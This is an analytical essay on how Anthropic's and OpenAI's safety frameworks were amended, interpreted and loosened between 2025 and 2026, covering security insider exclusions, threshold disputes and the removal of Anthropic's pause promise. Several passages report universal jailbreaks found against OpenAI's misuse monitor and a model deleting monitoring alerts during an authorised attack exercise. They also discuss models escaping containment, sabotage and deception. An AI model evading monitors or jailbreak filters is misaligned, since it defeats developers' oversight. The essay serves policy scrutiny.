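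He suggested several innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up. A late security review might have found a gap, which the company covered with temporary measures until the amendment. Or the company might have reached its decision about Opus 4 only after 14 May. He hoped this last explanation was wrong, because it would have left only eight days between the decision and the release. It would have been worse still if Anthropic had delayed the decision until it had lowered the standard.

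The public documents do not settle the matter. Anthropic wrote that it chose ASL-3 "in the lead up to releasing Claude Opus 4", but gave no date. It reported that outside auditors had suggested important improvements to its first design for the ASL-3 controls, but did not say whether any of these concerned insiders. Anthropic also has not said publicly whether it used any of the temporary measures its policy allowed.

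The word "quietly" is partly unfair, because Anthropic published the new version before the launch, with a marked-up copy and a written reason. Greenblatt himself credited it for tracking its changes in public. But the launch report lists sophisticated insiders as out of scope without mentioning that most of them had been in scope the week before. A reader who saw only the report would have concluded that Anthropic had met the standard it had long promised.

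This supports Greenblatt's broader complaint that outsiders could not verify the policy. They did not know how many employees the exclusion covered, what had prompted it or why Anthropic believed it had complied. The yearly outside review would cover only whether the company had followed its procedures. The amendment may also have weakened an internal check. Greenblatt observed that employees who understand security can judge Anthropic's most easily by asking how they would steal the weights themselves. Under the new standard, an engineer who found an easy way to do so would have had weaker grounds for complaining that Anthropic was breaking its rules.

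He guessed that the models of the time, with no protections at all, would cause about 50,000 expected deaths a year, which is a catastrophe but not the end of humanity. He did not think a temporary lapse in security for Opus 4 was "that big of a deal", and he thought most other developers had worse policies. But he was concerned that the same process would still be in use when the models were far more dangerous.

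In the discussion under his post, one reader took the episode as confirmation that a company would always revise its policy or its tests when they blocked a release. Another doubted that Anthropic's staff saw the policy as public relations but mostly agreed that it did not bind the company. This commenter expected the company's leaders to do what they thought best, editing the policy "in ways which are defensible" if necessary.

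### A dispute over the word "insider"

Six months later, Habryka (2025) argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Anthropic was probably in breach of the standard, which still covered corporate espionage teams despite the footnote. Anthropic runs Claude in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and, from November 2025, Microsoft. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered such a team to steal Claude, the team could get physical access to the machines holding the weights. It is extremely hard to protect a computer from somebody who can open it up.

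Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. Habryka then asked whether this held even if a partner's executives backed the theft. According to Habryka, Clinton answered that the May amendment had dealt with the concern by excluding sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky also said the scenario was out of scope.

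Their answer works only if "insiders" can include people who do not work for Anthropic. Karnofsky defended this reading by pointing to a US government definition of insider threats, and he doubted that cloud companies had teams dedicated to stealing from their partners. Habryka replied that the policy attaches the footnote to the words "internal employees", and that everyone else he had asked read it that way too. He estimated that the exclusion would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people on Anthropic's reading, while he and others had imagined 50 to 100. Karnofsky disputed that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access.

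Karnofsky then said he had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights themselves. The footnote refers to people with access to systems that process the weights, a potentially much larger group. He wrote that he was "not sure (even after asking around)" why it was worded that way, and said he would press for a clearer version.

Habryka had not shown that anyone could carry out the theft, and he estimated only about a 6% chance that one of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. He thought it sensible for Anthropic not to defend against it, but objected that the policy appeared to promise such a defence. He had the better reading of the text. If one of the policy's main advisers could not explain whom the exclusion covered, outsiders had little hope of checking whether Anthropic complied.

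### Two readings of the same standard

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky later attributed some of the confusion to disagreement about what "ASL-3 security" was supposed to achieve. Some people believed that even a technically skilled employee with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. Others believed that the standard did not cover such people. That goal was not very ambitious, and he thought the company probably met it even without its limits on outgoing data.

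The stricter version would certainly have been burdensome. A participant in the discussion of Greenblatt's post said strong protection could involve having a second, randomly chosen person inspect all the code and commands whenever a researcher worked directly with the weights, in offices and data centres cut off from the internet. Those rules would greatly slow a company that trains models by constant experiment.

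But the stricter reading was closer to what Anthropic had written in October 2024, when it made only a narrow exception for insiders. Its plans published at the same time included a programme against insider threats and simulated attacks by insiders. If the stricter reading was correct and its goal was out of reach, Anthropic could not have met its own standard in early May 2025, whereas under the looser reading the amendment only stated what the company already meant. Anthropic's policy let its chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer settle any unintended ambiguity, so the company could choose the reading under which it had complied.

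### What the requirement achieved, and what the amendment gave up

Karnofsky thought the policy had a mixed effect on security. It had started "a concerted effort" across the company, expanded the security team's capacity and focused attention on the weights. He thought the extra capacity was good and the limits on outgoing data were a reasonable bet. But he was no longer sure that protecting weights deserved priority over other kinds of security, and he worried that Anthropic had neglected many small, dull improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks.

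Anthropic would have built some of these defences anyway. Its model weights are among its most valuable assets, and it had publicly discussed two-person approval in July 2023, two months before it had a Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy is more likely to have prompted the limits on outgoing data. Anthropic did not include them in the security plans it published in October 2024, most companies had no equivalent, and Karnofsky credited the policy with "certainly more effort" on them. If he was right that the looser standard did not require them, the pressure to build them probably came from the stricter one. In that case, an unrealistic goal may have led to useful work before Anthropic dropped the goal, although Karnofsky preferred achievable goals.

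The amendment both corrected the security standard and lowered it. The correction is defensible for Opus 4 and the weapons threshold, because the main danger came from amateurs, jailbreaks were their easiest route, and full protection against trusted engineers would have taken substantial resources for a modest gain in safety. But Anthropic did not point to anything it had learned since October 2024. It could have made the same argument then, when it chose a much narrower exclusion, or in March 2025, when it last revised the policy, but instead made it when the standard was about to apply to a finished model.

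Anthropic had little justification for lowering the security standard for AI research. Opus 4 had not reached the AI research threshold, so the launch did not require a change there. The company could have excluded insiders for the weapons threshold alone and kept the old wording for models able to do a researcher's job, where theft by a rival would matter most. Instead, it loosened the shared standard for both. It said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders, but it no longer had to finish that work before training a more capable model.

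## Mid-2025 to early 2026: disputes over whether a threshold had been crossed

A safety requirement can weaken without anyone editing it, because the developer runs the tests, interprets the results and decides what unclear wording in its own policy means. If it concludes that a model is just short of a threshold, or that a clause does not apply, it does not have to provide the stronger safeguards. In the nine months after Claude Opus 4 came out, Anthropic faced such decisions over biology and AI research, and OpenAI faced one over cyberattacks.

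### Biology: good test scores and unproven danger

By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low. The scores did not prove that the risk was high either, because a model that answers virology questions well may still be little help to someone working in a laboratory. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was well inside it. The model scored 48% on a hard test of virology knowledge on which human experts averaged 22%, according to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on its abilities and safety tests.

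Anthropic wrote that when it was unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, it had "taken a precautionary approach" and applied the relevant safeguards. That description is accurate for Opus 4 and the ASL-3 weapons threshold.

Anthropic treated the next threshold, CBRN-4, differently. A model crosses CBRN-4 if it could raise a second-rank state bioweapons programme to the standard of a leading one. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November, that the case against a crossing was "less clear" than it would like. It gave the same warning about Opus 4.6, but decided both times that the model had not crossed the threshold. Part of the difficulty was that secrecy limited Anthropic's access to information about state programmes, so it did not know which kinds of help would matter most to them.

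One of Anthropic's tests shows how much depends on where the developer sets the threshold. The company asked PhD-level experts to use a model to plan the reconstruction of a difficult virus, and graders counted up to 18 critical failures in each plan. Fewer failures indicated a more dangerous model. Anthropic had originally said an average below 4.5 would be an important signal. Experts using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, not far above that. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the threshold to 1.8, and the average was 6.6.

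Neither model would have crossed the original line, so the change did not affect either decision. Anthropic said that, after consulting experts, it thought the new figure better reflected the problems people meet when they carry out a complex plan in a laboratory. That is plausible, since a plan with four critical failures probably would not work. But a future model now has to do much better on this test to cross the line, and Anthropic could make the change without amending its policy. The comparison between models is also rough, because the experts had four days with Opus 4.5 and three with Opus 4.6.

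### A trial with 153 novices

Anthropic wrote that it had looked for better evidence by "supporting an extensive wet-lab trial", in which people work with real cells and chemicals. It did not name the trial, but it probably meant the one reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), published on 18 February, six days before Anthropic's remark. The paper thanks four Anthropic employees for help with the study. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit through which the major AI developers share safety findings, partly funded the study. The paper also describes the study as the largest of its kind and earlier laboratory studies as tiny, short or both, which leaves few other candidates. Neither document confirms the connection.

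The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their tasks were harmless but together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked without guidance, so they had to figure out which materials to request and how to use the equipment. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

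The main measure was how many people completed three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%), so the trial found no sign that AI helped novices finish. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further through almost every stage of the work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

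Hardly anyone finished, so the main result is weak evidence of safety. The researchers had designed the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.6.

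The trial was also out of date by the time its results came out. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 arrived six weeks into the study, and Claude Opus 4.1 in its last week. Anthropic had released both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 before the results were published. The company had complained that such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the end.

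The researchers switched off the models' safety filters, so the trial was a fair test of what the models could do for someone who had bypassed them. But it tested novices, so it had little bearing on CBRN-4. Even for the lower threshold, a company could cite the headline result as a reason to relax safeguards, or the upper end of the range as a reason to keep them. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards. The trial would not have justified building them if the company had required proof of danger first.

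### Asking the staff about AI research

The threshold for AI research, AI R&D-4, was simpler. A model would cross it if it could fully replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company had built automated tests to show that its models were well short of this, and by November 2025 Opus 4.5 had roughly reached the tests' limits. For example, it scored 0.604 on one set of small research projects. Anthropic had set 0.6 as the score below which it could confidently say that a model had not crossed the threshold.

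Anthropic therefore asked 18 of its technical staff, most of them among the 30 heaviest users of its coding tool, to spend more than two hours each judging whether Opus 4.5 could do their research work. It decided the model would be below the threshold if fewer than half thought it could replace a junior researcher and the typical estimate of its productivity boost was below threefold. None of the 18 thought it could fully replace one, although two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats. The median estimate was that it doubled their productivity.

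The result was clear, but the standard was very loose. Anthropic would still have counted the model as below the threshold if eight of the 18 had said it could replace a junior researcher. A company that wanted to be sure would treat even two or three such answers as a warning, particularly from people who used the model all day.

The tests were even less useful for Opus 4.6, three months later. The model had passed most of them, and Anthropic called its case that the model had not crossed the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model". In one test of how much the model could speed up a piece of code, it achieved a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's usual software tools and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental set. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to reach 300-fold. The difference between the results with the usual and experimental tools suggested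 that better tools might bring out abilities that the standard tests had missed.

The decision now rested mainly on a second survey. Anthropic asked 16 staff whether Opus 4.6 could probably replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to the tools around it. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do so. Anthropic then contacted the five who had answered "likely" or "already". It reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported a final count of none out of 16.

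Anthropic had some reason to check, because several of the five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. But it did not report checking whether any of the eleven had misunderstood the question in the other direction. It had also not set a pass mark beforehand this time, and said only that it would expect many positive answers across most areas of its work if a model had crossed the threshold.

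Outsiders got an unusually close look at this survey, because Anthropic let METR see the questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identified several weaknesses:

- The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought there was a 45% chance and someone who thought there was almost none would have ticked the same box.
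- The questionnaire announced that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model needed ASL-4, and it asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Both might have nudged people towards lower answers.
- One of the five staff whom Anthropic contacted never directly said that the model was below the threshold, so the count of none out of 16 was not accurate. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.
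- A model could greatly speed up AI research without fully replacing anyone, for instance by running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five. It also agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but based this view largely on its own tests and the model's months of public use, during which nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of science. Given only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic was therefore probably right about the model, but its method could not have justified much confidence in that conclusion.

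Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as being in a "gray zone", where it was unclear how far the model was from the threshold. Under the company's own burden-of-proof rule, that doubt should have counted as a crossing. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was right to release the model under ASL-3 but that its system for deciding such questions "has broken down". He added that every other developer's system was worse.

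The decision made little practical difference. Anthropic already had the security that AI R&D-4 required, so the only remaining requirement was a written case about the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write such a report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, so that it would comply whether or not a model had crossed the threshold. It published the report on Opus 4.6 on 10 February, a few days after the launch. The threshold thus led to safety work even though Anthropic never declared that a model had reached it.

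### OpenAI and the missing misalignment safeguards

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) acknowledges that it had no definitive proof that the model had reached that level. But the model had passed all three of OpenAI's warning tests, so the company could not rule out that it had reached that level and applied its safeguards against misuse. Anthropic took the same precaution earlier with Opus 4.

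High capability in cybersecurity triggered a second set of protections against misalignment, in which a model works against its developer's intentions. OpenAI's framework required these protections "for large-scale internal deployment", because a model that is good at hacking might be able to break out of the systems that contain and monitor it. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. The group argued that this also broke SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

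OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In the system card, it had already noted that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require the safeguards only for a model that combined High cybersecurity skills with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, and it promised to clarify its meaning in future versions.

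The text gives OpenAI some support. In one of the framework's tables, the danger column describes a model escaping control "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". The safeguards column is headed as guidelines specific to the risk, so a reader could infer that they apply only when the whole risk is present. But neither the requirement itself nor the definition of High contains that condition. A second table requires a report on safeguards against misalignment for a model with High capabilities in any field. That passage is in a row about long-range autonomy, under the heading "Potential response", which gives OpenAI slight grounds to argue otherwise. The more natural reading is that of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, who wrote that he had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

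Under OpenAI's interpretation, a model dangerous enough to need the safeguards might also never trigger them, because nobody could show that it had met the second condition, long-range autonomy. OpenAI wrote that it had no robust way to measure this autonomy and no settled threshold for it, so it relied on other tests as rough substitutes and on its experts' judgement.

The system card contains evidence on both sides. OpenAI had no sign that the model was inclined to escape or to sabotage research, and an outside tester, Apollo Research, found low rates of deceptive behaviour. But OpenAI also wrote that the model's performance in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one exercise, the model found a key in a log file, used it to enter the system monitoring the attack, and deleted the alerts there. It had been told to attack the network, so this was not evidence that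 it would act against its operators, but the framework was meant to guard against this skill. American government testers saw the model still making new findings after tens of hours of work.

OpenAI could not show that the model lacked dangerous hacking skills or long-range autonomy. It assumed that the model had the hacking skills but waited for evidence of long-range autonomy.

These safeguards were unfinished. OpenAI had begun monitoring its internal use of such models five months earlier, but it reviewed their activity only afterwards. It wrote that reviewing activity afterwards could not prevent harm in the way that would be "adequate" for a formal report on the risks of internal deployment. On the stricter reading, OpenAI would have had to build a system that could intervene while the model was working, or limit how widely its own staff used the model. OpenAI said it was speeding up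 this work, but under its own reading it had no deadline.

The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and there appears to be no public ruling on the complaint. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards.

OpenAI also had to judge whether its misuse safeguards were good enough. Hired testers spent 1,375 hours attacking the monitor that blocks dangerous requests and found six complete universal jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed another in about ten hours, which worked on 78% of the test requests if the attacker could try each up to 200 times. OpenAI decided not to delay the release over the testers' jailbreaks because it could fix them and ban accounts that used them. It may have been right, but its framework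 set no number of jailbreaks that would require a delay.

### Doubt and the cost of safeguards

The table compares what the two companies did when they were unsure.

| Model | What was in doubt | Decision | State of the safeguards at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Could it help people with basic training make a weapon? | Apply the safeguards | Ready at launch |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Could it automate serious cyberattacks? | Apply the misuse safeguards | Ready at launch, with known jailbreaks |
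| Claude Opus 4.6 | Could it replace a junior researcher? | Not crossed, but write the report anyway | Finished within days of launch |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Could it transform a state weapons programme? | Not crossed | Never clearly defined |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Could it act alone over long periods? | Safeguards not required | Unfinished |

When it was unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, the companies were cautious if the safeguards were ready or cheap, and otherwise assumed it had not. Five cases cannot prove that cost drove the decisions. The CBRN-4 threshold was also much higher than the one for helping people with basic training, so Anthropic may have had less doubt that its models were below it. But simple arithmetic shows why cost would matter even to a company acting in good faith.

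Suppose a company is unsure whether its model has crossed a threshold. If it has, safeguards would prevent harm that the company values at $10 billion. If it has not, they would achieve nothing, but the company pays for them either way. The safeguards are worth having when the chance of a crossing is greater than their cost divided by the harm they would prevent. A $100 million filter is worth it if that chance is above 1%, and a $3 billion delay only if it is above 30%. These figures are invented, but they show that the same evidence can justify a cheap safeguard and be far too weak to justify an expensive one.

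The company also does not bear most of the harm. If it counts only a tenth of that harm, the filter is worthwhile to it only when the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is at least 10%, and the delay is never worthwhile, even if the model has certainly crossed. A rule requiring safeguards in cases of doubt is meant to stop a company from redoing this calculation for each model. The rule works only if the company admits that it is in doubt, and an expensive safeguard gives it a reason not to. Karnofsky later acknowledged this pressure at Anthropic.

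Anthropic expected the cost of safeguards to rise steeply at higher levels. It had been able to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place alone and at a reasonable price, but it thought that higher levels might be impossible to reach without help from governments and other developers. It cited the example of RAND's strictest standard for protecting model weights, which is designed to stop the most capable states and which RAND had described as "currently not possible". If a threshold required safeguards at that level, finding that a model might have crossed it could halt the company's work indefinitely. Anthropic had avoided a hard decision about AI R&D-4 by doing the required work for every new model, but that option is available only when a company can do the work before knowing whether it is required.

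## February 2026: Anthropic removes the promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which removed the promise to stop training if required safeguards were not ready in time. Anthropic did not believe any of its models needed more than its existing ASL-3 protections yet. But according to Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, its leaders saw a reasonable chance that one would within two years. The old policy would then have required defences against attacks by states, which he thought the company could not build in time without something close to a pause.

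### What Anthropic removed and what it kept

Version 2.2, in effect since May 2025, committed Anthropic to keeping the risks from its models "below acceptable levels". In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it aims to ensure that, for the world at large, "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". Under the new aim, the company can accept more danger in return for more benefit, whereas the earlier limit ruled out a sufficiently dangerous model however useful it was.

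In version 3.0, Anthropic also removed the procedures for carrying out a pause and its promise to notify the US government when a model needed more than ASL-2 protections. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to monitor new models during training, so that it could stop training before one matched the capabilities of a model whose security was not ready. It had also promised to warn staff that such pauses might happen and to run exercises to prepare for them.

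Anthropic kept its existing protections. Whatever its rivals do, it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 defences, including filters at least as strong as the first Constitutional Classifiers. Staff can still report suspected breaches, and outsiders still check about once a year whether the company has followed its procedures.

For more dangerous models, Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

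| What an AI system can do | What Anthropic will do alone | What it recommends to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make new weapons far more destructive than COVID-19 | Apply protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise governments on detection and response | Build defences that even well-funded teams are unlikely to defeat, probably including security against states |
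| Sabotage important work, such as the training of its successors | Report on the system's abilities and behaviour, and on how the company monitors it | Make a strong argument that the system will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Complete ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, test its models' behaviour and publish reports | Make a strong argument covering state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and the system's own goals |

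Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard for known weapons and sabotage but does not guarantee it. Its own plans for new weapons and automated research fall well short of its recommendations.

The largest reduction was in security. Under version 2.2, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research needed at least ASL-4 security, meaning protection against theft by states. In version 3.0, Anthropic no longer requires this of itself and instead recommends a similar standard to the whole industry, which it calls SL4 after the fourth of five levels in RAND's report on protecting model weights. Anthropic itself now promises only "moonshot" research projects that look for unconventional ways to keep out the best-resourced attackers.

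The recommendations on insiders are stricter than anything Anthropic had required of itself. In May 2025, it had excluded employees with access to the weights from the threats its security standard covered. It now recommends that developers of the most advanced systems restrict everyone who could misuse those systems, "up to and including the company's CEO".

Anthropic also merged its two thresholds for AI research, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5, into one at roughly the higher level. A model reaches the new threshold if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. As GovAI noted, Anthropic therefore no longer has to show, when a model reaches the lower threshold, that it has reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals to an acceptable level. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had struggled to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the lower threshold. The new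 sabotage category covers some of the same danger, but Anthropic only has to report the level of risk.

Without explanation, Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy. It also removed cyberattacks, which it had been studying as a possible threshold since October 2024.

### When Anthropic would still delay a model

Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both limited to models that have crossed the new AI research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

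Neither promise covers a close race that includes a careless company. If Anthropic and two rivals were all about to cross the threshold, and only one rival had strong safeguards, Anthropic would have no duty to wait, because it would have no clear lead and not all of its competitors would be careful. Anthropic could also have no duty to wait if it lacked information, because both promises depend on evidence about what other companies are building in private. Anthropic acknowledged that it would often have to rely on its best judgement.

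Anthropic also promised to make a "significant effort" to match any better safeguard that a competitor adopts, if it can do so at similar or lower cost. It will not necessarily delay a model to do this.

GovAI called this a change of baseline. Since October 2024, Anthropic had started from a high standard that it might lower if a rival was careless. It now starts from a lower standard and will raise it if its rivals are careful or far behind. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic can also now be the first to cross a threshold without the matching safeguards, even if the risk it adds is not small.

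One approval requirement became stricter. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by citing the danger that other companies' models already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report containing that argument. Under the old exception, the board had to approve lower safeguards but only had to consult the trust.

Karnofsky saw the promises about competitors as a signal of Anthropic's intentions. He expected them to do little good or harm, because a company usually knows too little about its rivals to make a firm promise that depends on them.

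### Anthropic's case

Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would persuade others to act. When a model crossed one, the company would apply the safeguards and show its evidence to governments and other developers, who might then require the same. But its tests often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. Nine months after adopting ASL-3 protections as a precaution, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, according to Karnofsky. Anthropic said this uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

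Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped. California, New York and the European Union had begun to require safety frameworks, which the company counted as a success. But it wrote that US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that discussions of safety had not gained "meaningful traction at the federal level".

The safeguards for later models looked too hard for one company to build. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Instead, it admitted the problem and rewrote the policy before any model reached those levels.

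Anthropic argued mainly that safety depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused to finish its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence policy. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

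Karnofsky weighed the reasons differently and saw the change mainly as correcting a badly designed policy. He wrote that neither high risk from current models nor a recent loss of hope in regulation had prompted it. He had been pushing for the change since February 2025. Anthropic published two more versions of the policy containing the promise to pause, in March and May 2025, while Karnofsky, one of its main advisers on the policy, was arguing for removing that promise.

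### The research gap above ASL-3

Anthropic claimed that later safeguards might be out of reach, citing RAND's statement that its top security level, SL5, is "currently not possible". RAND expected that achieving SL5 would take help from national security agencies.

RAND's statement is good evidence about SL5, but the standard that Anthropic moved into its recommendations is closer to SL4. Version 2.2 had set ASL-4 security as a minimum and warned that a higher standard might be necessary, so the statement doesn't show that the minimum was impossible. In the same version, Anthropic described its required safeguards as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". The argument that even the minimum would come too late rests mostly on Karnofsky's judgement. He thought that truly protecting the weights from states would take measures so extreme that no company could adopt them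 soon and still develop AI quickly.

The obstacle to addressing the danger of a model pursuing its own goals is scientific. Karnofsky wrote that researchers remain very uncertain about how large this risk is and how to reduce it. Some of the dangers are hard to prepare for because they may appear only in highly advanced systems, and nobody knows whether much of the current research will succeed. He thought AI might speed up safety research enough to solve the problem, but also that developers might end up making an educated guess about how dangerous their systems were.

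The promise to pause was supposed to make a company work on such problems early, but Karnofsky's account suggests that it had little such effect above ASL-3. The urgency that had driven the ASL-3 work was gone because the next goals were daunting and abstract. Staff could gamble on long shots that would probably waste resources, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. He illustrated the value of achievable goals with a five-kilometre run, in which he gets a better time by aiming for his personal best than for the world record.

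His account is informative but incomplete. Staff may have lacked urgency partly because Anthropic had never worked out what ASL-4 safeguards would consist of, which left them without a definite target. An intermediate goal, such as protection against some kinds of state attack by a certain date, might have produced more research without requiring the impossible.

Karnofsky also argued that the old requirements distorted Anthropic's assessment of risk. Declaring that a model had reached CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 would have forced the company to pause or slow down, which would have hurt it badly and, in his view, done little to benefit the public. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but he expected it to grow.

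This is a serious problem for any rule that a company enforces on itself. Removing the penalty makes it easier for Anthropic to admit that a model is dangerous, but the admission also has less effect. Anthropic can now state in a published report that the risk is high and continue, provided it explains why. GovAI doubted that such a report would alarm anyone as much as a pause would.

### The argument against pausing alone

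Karnofsky expected a pause by Anthropic alone to help its rivals. Some were not far behind, and he thought they would see a pause as an opportunity and would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. Since Anthropic could not prove that its models were dangerous, he thought the public would see the company as deluded and alarmist, and might take later warnings less seriously.

He also thought that the leader of a race is in the best position to propose a truce, because a company that has stopped has less to offer the others than one that looks likely to win. He did not rule out a pause, and had written a private document on the circumstances that might justify one. Those circumstances would depend on the evidence and the political situation at the time, and he did not think anyone could specify them well enough in advance to make a binding promise.

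This argument for carrying on assumes that rivals' safeguards are worse, and it becomes weaker as the company's own safeguards approach theirs. Suppose a company pauses and some of its customers move to rivals whose models are twice as dangerous for the same amount of use. The total danger rises if more than half of the customers move. If the rivals' models are only 10% more dangerous, the total danger rises only if more than about 91% move. These figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out effects on the pace of AI development and on government policy.

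One reader of Karnofsky's defence made a similar point, arguing that "cautious" and "incautious" describe what a company does, so a company that races to keep up with an incautious rival is no longer cautious. Anthropic can partly answer this objection because it promised to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever other companies do, but that promise doesn't cover safeguards above that level. Mowshowitz expected the conduct of other companies to become "a basically universal excuse" for going ahead whenever stopping would be expensive.

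Other critics thought that Anthropic treated political will as outside its control. One wrote that if competition was forcing the company to abandon measures needed for human survival, it should say so as loudly as possible and campaign for a general pause. Karnofsky had agreed that the world could not leave safety to companies, but another reader complained that he had said so in a single sentence deep in a long document. GovAI argued more mildly that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic's own logic implies that it should campaign harder for regulation. The old promise had given the company a commercial reason to do so, since a rule binding everyone would have spared it from having to pause alone.

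### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Karnofsky wrote that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He had always expected the policy to change fundamentally as the company learned from it, and he was frustrated that people treated the first version as sacred.

Habryka replied that the impression came from more than the wording. He said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses, who had himself tied up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. According to Habryka, employees also said they were aiming for security against state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they could not achieve it. He added that Karnofsky had consistently described the policy as a weaker commitment.

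In 2023, a critic complained that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause. Evan Hubinger, who had helped Anthropic draft the policy, replied that the conditions under which Anthropic "commits to pausing" were "very clear", quoted the passage in bold, and called such criticism "exceedingly lazy". Mowshowitz reprinted the exchange in his article and noted that Habryka had once set up a prediction market on whether the commitments would ever force a pause. By April 2026, the market's estimated probability was about zero.

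After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger replied that he had been defending the clarity of the rules and had not claimed that Anthropic would never change them. He added that he had always said the policies would work mainly by turning into regulation, and that people should expect less of them now that this looked extremely unlikely. His account of the exchange is accurate, since the critic had asked what the conditions were. But a reader told that a company "commits to pausing" under certain conditions would not naturally infer that it might remove the conditions before they applied.

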